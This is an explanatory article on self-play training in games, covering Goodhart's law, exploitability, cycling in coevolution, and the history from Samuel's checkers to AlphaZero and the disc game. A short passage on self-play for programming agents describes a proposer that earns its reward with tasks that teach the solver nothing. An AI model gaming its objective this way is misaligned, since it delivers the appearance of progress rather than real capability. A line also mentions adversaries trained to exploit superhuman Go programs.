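# Self-play, Goodhart's law and the limits of competitive training

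## What self-play optimises, and what it is meant to achieve

Self-play trains an AI system at a competitive task by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs that learned this way, wholly or in part, have outplayed top humans at Go, chess and poker. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where one role sets problems and another answers them.

Self-play training improves a system's success against its current opponent, a measure that takes little computation and requires no human examples. The builders of a Go program, however, want it to beat opponents it has never met, and some hope for abilities that extend well beyond Go. Success against the current opponent can rise without achieving either goal.

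### The training loop

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its moves. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a probability for each possible move. The opponent is the policy on the other side, and the payoff is the number each side receives when the game ends. A game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero. It is symmetric if both sides have the same options and swapping the players swaps the payoffs. Chess is not quite symmetric because White moves first, but it becomes symmetric if the players draw lots for colours.

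In the simplest version of the method, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls vanilla self-play, the policy plays a batch of games against a copy of itself. A learning algorithm uses the results to make the policy more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. The adjusted policy then replaces the copy, and the next batch begins.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a well-documented case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a network starts from random play and chooses moves for both sides with the help of a search through possible continuations. The rules of the game determine the score of the final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network to predict that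 score more accurately and to bring its initial move choices closer to those the search produced. The updated network then plays the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor, a new network became the opponent only after it had won 55% of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped that check and always used the latest network.

This arrangement is appealing partly because the opponent is always about the right strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why that matters using the Elo system, the chess rating scheme in which the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning. The curve that links the two flattens at the ends, so an agent that plays a far weaker opponent wins nearly every game whatever small change it makes, and the results don't indicate which changes help. A copy of the agent never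 falls that far behind. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, describes the effect as a moving curriculum, in which opponents are weak at first and get stronger as the policy improves. With the study's limited training, playing the current policy worked better than playing a fixed opponent, and slightly better than playing a mix of older versions.

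A second drawback of a fixed opponent is that an agent can learn to beat that opponent without learning to beat others, and its score against that opponent won't show this. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two agents with the same configuration in simulated air hockey. One learned only against a fixed baseline player, while the other also used self-play. The agent without self-play beat the baseline by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7.

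### The score against oneself

Self-play avoids that problem, but in a symmetric zero-sum game a policy's average payoff against itself is always zero. Let φ(v, w) be the average payoff to policy v when it plays policy w. Whatever v gains, w loses, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), which is the property Balduzzi and colleagues use to define such a game. When both players use policy v, this gives φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so φ(v, v) = 0.

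This argument does not depend on v. A superhuman chess policy and one that picks legal moves at random both score exactly zero on average against themselves, or 50% if draws count as half a win, so the self-play score does not show how strong a policy is.

Within a round, the adjusted policy can still score above zero against the copy it has just moved away from, and AlphaGo Zero's 55% check measured that margin. But the margin is relative to the copy, and it disappears as soon as the new policy takes the copy's place. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a documentation page for people who train game-playing agents, advises against tracking progress by total reward in adversarial games, because the reward depends entirely on the opponent's skill. It recommends Elo ratings instead. These ratings help, but they are also relative. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020)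 points out that match results only rank agents against one another, and that the order can change depending on which agents are compared.

A small experiment by Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, shows how badly the self-play win rate can mislead. Two agents compete to claim tiles on a 10 × 10 grid, and whoever holds more after 250 steps wins. The agents were separate networks trained against each other, not copies of one network, but their win rate against each other still stayed near 50% throughout, much as it would with copies. Singh also tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. It won 73.5% of those games after 8,000 episodes of training, but only 21.6% after 12,000. This was a single run of a small system, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens, only that one can happen with no sign of trouble in the training score.

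### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory offers a measure of strength that does not depend on the particular opponent. It starts from the best response, the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game, which is zero if the game is symmetric.

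Exploitability is how much a best response gains against a policy beyond the value of the game, the definition found in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) among many other places. Zero means that no opponent can do better than the value. (Timbers and colleagues average the figure over the two players. For one policy that plays both sides of a symmetric game this comes to the same thing.)

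Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a policy throws rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Each row of the table shows one possible reply by an opponent and its score against each of the policy's throws, weighted by how often the policy makes that throw.

| Reply | From rock (50%) | From paper (30%) | From scissors (20%) | Average payoff |
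|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

Paper is the best response, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3. An opponent who mixes throws cannot score higher, because a mixture's expected score is a weighted average of the scores in the rows. Here too, the policy scores zero against itself, since weighting the last column by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives −0.05 + 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.

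A policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has zero exploitability, because any move the opponent makes is equally likely to win, lose or tie. If both players use this policy, they are at the equilibrium.

Now suppose self-play starts from the 50-30-20 policy and the learning algorithm finds the exact best response. The new policy throws paper every time. It scores +0.3 against the old copy, the highest possible score. But exploitability has risen from 0.3 to 1, the maximum, because an opponent who always throws scissors wins every round.

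### The equilibrium guarantee and its condition

There is a good theoretical reason to expect better than this, at least in some games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium policy gets at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching to another policy, and because the game is zero-sum, the player cannot lose from such a switch. The player's average payoff against any opponent is therefore at least the equilibrium payoff, which is the value of the game.

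MacQueen and Wright, in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, trace the result back to John von Neumann in 1928 and make it the basis for trusting self-play in such games: if self-play reaches equilibrium, the resulting policy will hold up against opponents it never trained with. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this perfect defence. It adds a convenient fact, that equilibrium policies in these games are interchangeable. One player can take a policy from one equilibrium, the other player from a different one, and the pair is still an equilibrium. It does not matter, then, which equilibrium a training run happens to find. (With more than two players, or partly shared interests, the guarantee lapses.)

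But the guarantee applies only to equilibrium policies, which self-play does not automatically produce. Singh's agent clearly did not learn one. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy would score at least half the points against any opponent, but this agent lost more than three quarters of its games to an opponent playing random moves. A best response would do at least as well as the random player, so the agent's exploitability is at least about 28 percentage points of win rate.

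Whether training reaches equilibrium depends on the algorithm. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) describes how policies circle the equilibrium without settling on it under the most natural rule, in which each player keeps adjusting its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff. The average of the policies over time does converge, but practitioners who train large networks keep the last network, not an average. The last policy can be much more exploitable than the average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who spends equal time on all rock, all paper and all scissors averages out to equal thirds, which is the equilibrium, but has exploitability 1 at every moment.

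Some methods do reach an equilibrium. A common fix adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference policy, which damps the circling. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liu and colleagues proved that one form of this fix reaches an approximate equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the number of states. But large games are difficult because they have so many states. Timbers and colleagues, for example, put Go at around 10^170 decision points.

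It is also hard to check whether a policy is near equilibrium in a large game, because computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. That is barely feasible for the two-player, limited-betting form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go. The usual substitute is to train an opponent to beat the policy and measure how much it wins. The result is only a lower bound on how much the policy can lose, because a stronger opponent might win more. For the same reason, an opponent's failure to win is weak evidence that the policy is near equilibrium.

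Where exploitability can be computed exactly, it can differ considerably from match results. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent at Leduc, a toy version of poker. The agent lost an average of 0.72 per game against a near-equilibrium player. Best responses to its play in the two seats gained 4.78 in total, slightly more than the 4.74 gained by best responses to random play.

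### Goodhart's law

The general form of the problem is older than any of these systems. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people lean on it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A dealership that pays its staff by the number of cars sold may find them selling cars at a loss. The number of sales used to go along with profit, and the bonus gave people a reason to pull the two apart. In machine learning the measure is a proxy objective, a quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers really want, and Goodhart's law is the observation that such a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once something optimises it. "Tends to" matters here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point formally: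 a correlation between proxy and goal under ordinary conditions does not imply that the policy which maximises the proxy also maximises the goal, but nor does it follow that every proxy turns harmful, or that more optimisation always makes things worse. It depends on the measure, on the choices available and on the setting. (There are several distinct ways for a proxy to fail, and self-play does not fit all of them equally well.)

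In self-play, the proxy is success against the current opponent. Unusually, this measure changes every time the agent does. A car salesman's bonus is based on the same measure in January and June, but a score of +0.3 against last week's policy and +0.3 against this week's are results on two different tests.

### Three things the score may stand for

Whether the proxy is good depends on what it is a proxy for, and it is easy to confuse three quite different targets.

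One is strength against the worst opponent. Exploitability measures it, and it is the right target when somebody may study the policy at leisure and look for a weakness. It is also a harsh standard. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because in each case some opponent wins every time. Nobody would call them equally good at chess. (Their suggestion is to look as well at how much training an attacker needs before it starts winning.)

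When most people call a player strong, they mean something closer to strength against the human professionals, rival programs or ordinary users it will face after training. This can't be reduced to a single number until someone specifies the opponents. The practical approach is to reserve some opponents for testing only and report results against them. MacQueen and Wright's definition shows how the choice of opponents affects the measure. They take the payoff a policy gets with its training partners and subtract the lowest payoff it gets against any member of a chosen set of new opponents. This is a worst-case measure like exploitability if the set contains every possible policy, but the difference may be much smaller if the set contains only plausible opponents.

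The two targets can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose the opponents met later all play the 50-30-20 policy from the table. Always throwing paper earns 0.3 a round against them, while equal thirds earns nothing. Equal thirds is better by exploitability, however, scoring 0 where always throwing paper scores 1. An equilibrium policy is safe against everyone, but it may win far less than it could against weak players. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) therefore score agents on both measures in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. Their benchmark pits an agent against 43 programs from past tournaments, some of them deliberately weak, over enough rounds for it to learn an opponent's habits. Playing equal thirds in every round would be unexploitable there, but its expected return would be zero. Several learning methods found good counter-strategies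 to the field, though they still lost to the top programs.

The last and most ambitious of the three targets is skill at other tasks. The theory so far gives no reason to expect it, because the equilibrium guarantee covers only the game being trained on. A perfect rock-paper-scissors policy, for example, picks each move at random with equal probability, which involves no skill that could transfer to another task.

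In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. AlphaZero partly supported this hope about the method, since one algorithm learned three games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and nothing the chess network learned went into the Go network. It would be a different and much stronger result if a policy became more capable in general because it played one game very well.

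Language models have made that stronger hope a practical question, because a model that trains on problems it creates is supposed to get better at problems people care about. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows how much the choice of game matters. It assumes that extensive self-play in Go or chess will reach superhuman level given enough computing power and a large enough model. It then analyses a game for programming agents in which a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. The proposer earns most when the solver succeeds at a certain low rate. The paper finds that a clever enough proposer has several ways to hit that rate with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful.

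## 1959 to 2018: from checkers to AlphaZero, with early warnings from coevolution

In 1955, Arthur Samuel of IBM finished a checkers program that learned from experience, and he showed it on television in February 1956. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained how the program learned by playing against itself and frankly described what went wrong. Later researchers ran into several of the same problems, and AlphaZero's training loop, almost sixty years later, has much in common with Samuel's.

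### Samuel's checkers program

The program chose its moves by looking ahead, normally at least three moves, and scoring the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. The program then worked back from those positions, assuming that it would take the highest score available on its own turns and that its opponent would take the lowest. It learned by changing the weights of 16 features and occasionally replacing one of them with another from a reserve list.

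Nobody could supply correct scores to learn from, so Samuel used scores from the program's own look-ahead. A score that takes several future moves into account is usually more reliable than a score for the position alone. After each move, the program compared its earlier, direct score with the new look-ahead score and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer.

In a footnote, Samuel points out a flaw in this reasoning. A program could achieve perfect agreement without learning anything about checkers by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by keeping the piece difference in the score as a term the program could not alter. This is an early case of Goodhart's law in machine learning, with agreement between scores as the proxy for good judgement.

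Samuel first had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received a copy of Alpha's weights. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, which was a crude way to get it out of a dead end.

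The first test lasted 28 games. The table sets Alpha's results against Beta beside Samuel's account of how well the program was playing.

| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | Improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5–2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2–5 | Approaching better than average |

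Alpha had its worst results when it was playing its best checkers. This was at least partly because Beta copied Alpha whenever Alpha won, so each win gave Alpha a stronger opponent. Samuel also tested the program against people and on recorded master games, where he counted how many legal moves it ranked above and below the master's choice.

Samuel traced the program's erratic learning to several causes. When Beta blundered, Alpha's position improved, and Alpha often changed its weights as though its earlier evaluation had been wrong, so Samuel made these changes less drastic. New features tended to dominate the evaluation on little evidence, so he introduced them less often. Spectacular moves received credit that belonged to the quiet moves before them. Because Alpha could win a game by luck, he required a majority of wins before Beta copied Alpha's weights.

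In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel took this as a sign of greater stability, but warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had disabled the copying for some of the games. He also noted that the program played a good middle game but, surprisingly, still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner after 28 games.

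### TD-Gammon and the dice

The first self-taught program to come close to the best human players played backgammon, a race between two sets of pieces in which dice determine the available moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the chances of each possible result from a given position. It plays both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate for the player whose turn it is.

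Temporal difference learning, the method in the title, adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it, and the last estimate of a game towards the actual result. If Yₜ is the estimate at step t and w stands for the network's weights, the change after each step is

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

The bracketed term is the surprise, the amount by which the estimate has just changed. The gradient ∇Yₖ gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise the estimate made at step k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches, and α sets the size of the correction. Samuel's program also learned by comparing earlier scores with later ones, but Tesauro's estimates were tied to real wins and losses at the end of every game.

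The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Early games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, it played roughly as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-designed features. Adding those features to the self-taught network produced TD-Gammon.

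TD-Gammon 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's top players. Version 2.1, which also searched a short way ahead, finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie after 40 games. These are small samples for a dice game. But experts also had the program play out disputed positions thousands of times, and the results led them to abandon an opening move that had been standard for 30 years.

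Self-play had a poor reputation at the time, and Tesauro attributed its success in backgammon partly to the dice. Dice rolls lead to positions that neither player would have chosen, so the network learns about far more of the game. Even random players eventually finish a game, because of the dice and the rule that pieces only move forward. The dice also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, so it is easier to learn. Tesauro warned that without dice, a program may keep to a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". He cited such problems in checkers and Go.

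Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, used a far simpler learning method to test how much the game had helped. Their champion started as a small neural network with every weight set to zero. Each challenger was a copy of the champion with random noise added to its weights. The two played a few games, and if the challenger won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The method used no gradients and no estimates of who was winning.

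Pollack and Blair tracked progress with a held-out opponent that played no part in training: PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The champion went from winning no games against PUBEVAL to winning about a third after 20,000 rounds of challenges. Its results against PUBEVAL then began to falter, while challengers beat the champion more and more often. The researchers suspected drift, because a slightly different network could easily win a challenge of so few games by luck.

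Requiring more wins from the challenger fixed this, and after 100,000 rounds the champion was winning 40% of its games against PUBEVAL. But when Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times, only one run produced a competitive player, because the requirement had become stricter too early in the other nine. When they instead tightened the requirement based on how often challengers were winning, all ten runs worked, though none quite matched the original.

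They also examined what makes backgammon forgiving. As long as the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, each side's chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move can affect the result and a learner can find out whether it was a good one. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result, and a learner gains little from the remaining moves.

This is good evidence that backgammon does not need a sophisticated learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence about the role of the dice, because Pollack and Blair did not run the same method on a comparable game without them. Their player was also much weaker than the later versions of TD-Gammon, and Tesauro disputed part of their comparison with his 1992 networks. Their companion paper, *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, argues more generally that success may depend more on the task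 than on the details of the algorithm.

### Two populations scored against each other

Pollack and Blair borrowed the word coevolution from biology, where it describes species that adapt to each other. The computer version copies high-scoring programs with slight changes and deletes low-scoring ones. Competitive coevolution typically uses two populations, and a program's score comes only from its contests with members of the other.

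Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, gave an early demonstration of what coevolution could achieve. The aim was to find the shortest possible sorting network for lists of 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that puts a list in order. Each step compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The best network then known for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons.

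Hillis first evolved 65,536 sorting networks at a time, scoring them on sample lists. The best network needed 65 comparisons. After a few generations nearly all the networks passed nearly all the tests, so the scores no longer showed which were better. Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as a second population. Each test was a set of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that the opposing network failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

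Hillis wanted strength against the worst opponent, and he could measure it exactly, which isn't possible in most games. A network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 items, and a computer can check all 65,536 lists of zeros and ones.

### Telling progress from change

In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, and found that the pursuers' score against the current evaders did not show whether either side was improving. The win rate in self-play has the same problem. If the pursuers caught half the evaders in both generation 100 and generation 500, the two sides could have become better or worse, or could just have changed their habits. The problem is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

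To measure progress, Cliff and Miller saved the best individual from each generation and played it against the best opponents from every earlier generation. If the generation-500 pursuer catches the evaders of generation 400 but not those of generation 50, it has lost an ability its ancestors had. A pursuer that catches them all has made progress against past opponents, but it may still lose to a kind of evader that never arose in that run, so this test can't replace testing against held-out opponents.

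In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied coevolution in even simpler settings, which they called number games. Each player is a number or a pair of numbers, and a fixed rule determines who wins. A player's quality is clear from its numbers, so researchers can compare it with the player's score against its opponents. Coevolution can fail even in these games, which illustrate two of the four failures that researchers in this field named.

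### Cycling, forgetting, disengagement and mediocrity

Cycling means that a population keeps returning to strategies it has abandoned, even though each strategy beats the one it replaced. It can happen when results are intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if it has no such loops, so that its policies can be ranked in a single order.

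In one of the number games, each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in whichever dimension the two are closer. Take A = (2, 9), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 6). A and B are closer on the second number, so A wins by 9 to 8. B and C are also closer on the second, so B wins by 8 to 6. But C and A are closer on the first, so C wins by 3 to 2. A population that moves from C to B to A and back to C beats its predecessor at all three steps but ends where it started, with its second number falling from 9 to 6 on the last step.

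Forgetting is the loss of a skill that current opponents no longer test. Suppose chess players learn to avoid an opening trap, so their opponents stop setting it. Random changes can then erode the defence without lowering anyone's score, and eventually the trap works again.

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced a remedy for this in the 1990s, called the hall of fame. It stores strong individuals from earlier generations and makes the current population play against a sample of them. Rosin and Belew tried it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, together with a scoring rule that rewarded players for beating opponents few others could beat. But the stored opponents only test the skills needed to beat earlier generations. In later experiments by other researchers, individuals evolved with a hall of fame improved more steadily against their own predecessors but still lost to individuals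 evolved without one.

Disengagement happens when one side wins everything, so that neither learns. In the simplest number game, the higher number wins. Suppose one population contains numbers from 40 to 45 and the other contains numbers from 60 to 70. Every member of the second population beats every member of the first, so 70 scores no better than 60, and 45 scores no better than 40. Selection can then no longer favor higher numbers, and both populations change at random. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) tested the counterintuitive remedy of making the attacking population less aggressive. The idea is that a host can still respond to a parasite that doesn't overwhelm it. The remedy worked well in a simple model, and experiments with sorting networks suggested that it could help in practical problems too.

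In the last of the four failures, both sides settle into mediocre play. Pollack and Blair called this a mediocre stable state, and Sevan Ficici and Pollack used the phrase in the title of a 1998 paper on the difficulties of coevolution. For example, two tic-tac-toe programs might always play the same opening and always draw. Neither can easily gain by changing, and neither learns how to punish a bad move elsewhere on the board.

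Pollack and Blair distinguish a zero-sum game from the learning process around it, in which opponents can end up cooperating. In their setup a champion survives by not losing to challengers, so a champion that steers every game towards a draw is hard to replace, even if it plays badly in all the positions it avoids. If the rules forbid draws, two players can get the same effect by taking turns to lose. Pollack and Blair compare this to a teacher who asks easy questions and receives good evaluations from students who get all the answers right. In backgammon the dice make such cooperation difficult because neither player can keep the game on a chosen path.

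*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) still lists cycling, forgetting and collapse as common results of coevolution. It attributes them to the way a score, or even a ranking, can change drastically when the opponents change.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

For years, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi.

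Each system centres on one neural network with two outputs. The policy output assigns a probability p(a) to every legal move a in a given position. The value output, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is.

The network does not choose moves directly. The program first carries out a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time: 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. Each exploration starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest value of

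Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached so far through move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows. The search repeats this choice at each position, for both players in turn, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path.

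The search can improve on the network. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the network gives a capture p = 0.8 and a quiet move p = 0.2. The search finds that the capture allows a strong reply, so its value is −0.5, while the value of the quiet move is +0.3. If those values stay constant and c = 1.25, then after 800 explorations the search will have tried the quiet move about 766 times and the capture about 34 times, or about 4% of the total.

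These shares, written π(a), become the network's lesson. The complete loop has four steps:

1. The current network plays games against itself, running a search before every move and choosing moves according to the shares.
2. For each position, the program stores the shares π and the final result z, on the same scale as v.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's shares.
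4. The adjusted network guides the next searches, which can then start from better guesses and see further.

Samuel's checkers program trained its immediate evaluation of a position to agree with the result of its look-ahead search. AlphaZero trains its choice of moves this way, but it trains its value estimates on the actual results of games, so a network that gave every position the same value would not be rewarded for consistency.

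### Results, and the failures kept in check

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In a 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues then reported three 100-game matches between AlphaZero and leading programs.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
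| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and had to play at a fixed rate of one minute per move. In 2018 DeepMind published a rematch of 1,000 games with more memory and tournament time limits, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish and Elmo had played no part in the training, so these results are evidence that AlphaZero was strong against opponents it had not trained against, as well as against earlier versions of the same network.

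Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. DeepMind rated the full system at 5,185 Elo points, and the same network at 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest without searching. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would score about five points in a million games against the full system. Search also addressed Samuel's complaint about bad play. It looks for the opponent's best replies, so a move that works only against a blunder gets a low value, even if recent opponents blundered.

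Disengagement was unlikely because the same network played both sides, so the two were always equally strong. To guard against forgetting, AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games, including those played by earlier networks. Its 55% check was similar to Samuel's majority rule but stricter, though AlphaZero's results without such a check suggest that it was not essential in these games.

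Tesauro had predicted that games without dice would need another source of randomness, and both systems added one. They mixed noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, and AlphaGo Zero picked each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried each option. This made it harder for self-play to settle into one narrow line of play.

The choice of games probably helped prevent cycling. In chess, shogi and Go, both players see the whole board, so an optimal player never needs to hide its intentions by choosing moves at random, as it would in rock-paper-scissors or poker. This doesn't rule out cycles among imperfect players, even in Go. DeepMind had strong results but no proof that training would avoid such cycles.

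Search is also limited by its dependence on the network. It mostly explores moves that the network rates highly, and it uses the network's values for both sides. If the network is wrong about a type of position that rarely comes up in self-play, the search can repeat the error and neither player will exploit it. Attackers later found such a weakness in superhuman Go programs by training opponents only to beat them.

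## 2018 to 2020: why beating the last version need not be progress

Self-play rests on the assumption that if every new policy beats the one before it, the newest policy beats them all, as Balduzzi and colleagues spelled out in 2019. This assumption can fail when results are cyclic, and most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers, mostly at DeepMind, found ways to separate the transitive part of a game from the cyclic part. They also showed that ordinary ratings don't show the cycles, and proposed a reason why plain self-play had still worked so well in chess and Go.

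### Strength scores and what they leave over

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that in any symmetric zero-sum game φ(v, w), the average payoff to policy v against policy w, splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + ψ(v, w)

The term in brackets is the transitive part, the difference between the two policies' strength scores. "Transitive" here requires more than having no loops, because it also fixes the margins. If A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 0.3, A has to beat C by exactly 0.5.

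The remainder, ψ(v, w), is the cyclic part. For every policy v, it averages to zero over all opponents w, so v's gains from it against some opponents cancel its losses from it against others.

This property also gives a way to compute the strength score. If we average both sides of the equation over all opponents w, the cyclic part disappears and the average of f(w) is a constant, which we can set to zero because only differences between scores matter. Then f(v) equals the average payoff of v against the whole population. In practice, a researcher plays every policy against every other and averages each row of the results, as in this made-up example.

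| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Strength score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

A has the highest score and C the lowest. On strength alone C would lose to A by 0.4, but the cyclic part adds 0.5 in C's favour, so C wins by 0.1. If a self-play run has reached A and the learning algorithm then finds C, the switch will count as an improvement, even though A has the best average result and C the worst. The payoff against the current opponent is the sum of the strength and cyclic parts, so it doesn't show how much came from each.

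The split depends on which policies are in the population and how much weight each one gets. If the population contains only rock and paper, paper looks stronger, and the cycle appears only when scissors is added. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that a policy that seems dominated may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed yet.

### The disc game

To show self-play failing completely, Balduzzi and colleagues used a game with no transitive part at all. In a simple version, each policy is a point on a circle of radius 1, and v = (v₁, v₂) scores

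v₂w₁ − v₁w₂

against w = (w₁, w₂). This equals the sine of the angle by which v is ahead of w, measured anticlockwise. A policy therefore beats everything up to half a turn behind it and loses to everything up to half a turn ahead. Three points spaced 120 degrees apart play rock-paper-scissors.

The payoff to v rises fastest along its gradient, (−w₂, w₁). In self-play the opponent is a copy of the policy, so w = v and the gradient is (−v₂, v₁), at right angles to v. If the policy takes a step of length 0.1 in that direction and then rescales to get back onto the circle, it turns by the angle whose tangent is 0.1, about 5.7 degrees. Each later version does the same from its new position.

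| Version | Total turn | Payoff against the previous version | Payoff against version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 16 | 91.4° | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| 31 | 177.0° | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 32 | 182.7° | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 47 | 268.4° | +0.10 | −1.00 |

Every version beats its predecessor by the same margin. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, that margin means winning about 55% of games, roughly the win rate a new network needed to pass AlphaGo Zero's check. Yet version 32 loses to version 0, and version 47 loses to it by the largest possible margin. Version 63 is almost the same policy as version 0.

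Testing against earlier versions, as Cliff and Miller did with their pursuers and evaders, would expose this, but not soon. Versions 0 to 31 all lie within half a circle, so each beats all the earlier ones, which looks like unbroken progress. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved a general form of this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Apart from borderline cases, the results in a disc game contain no loops if the centre lies outside the shape spanned by the players' points, and form one big loop if it lies inside. Both cases can occur under the same rules and even with many of the same players.

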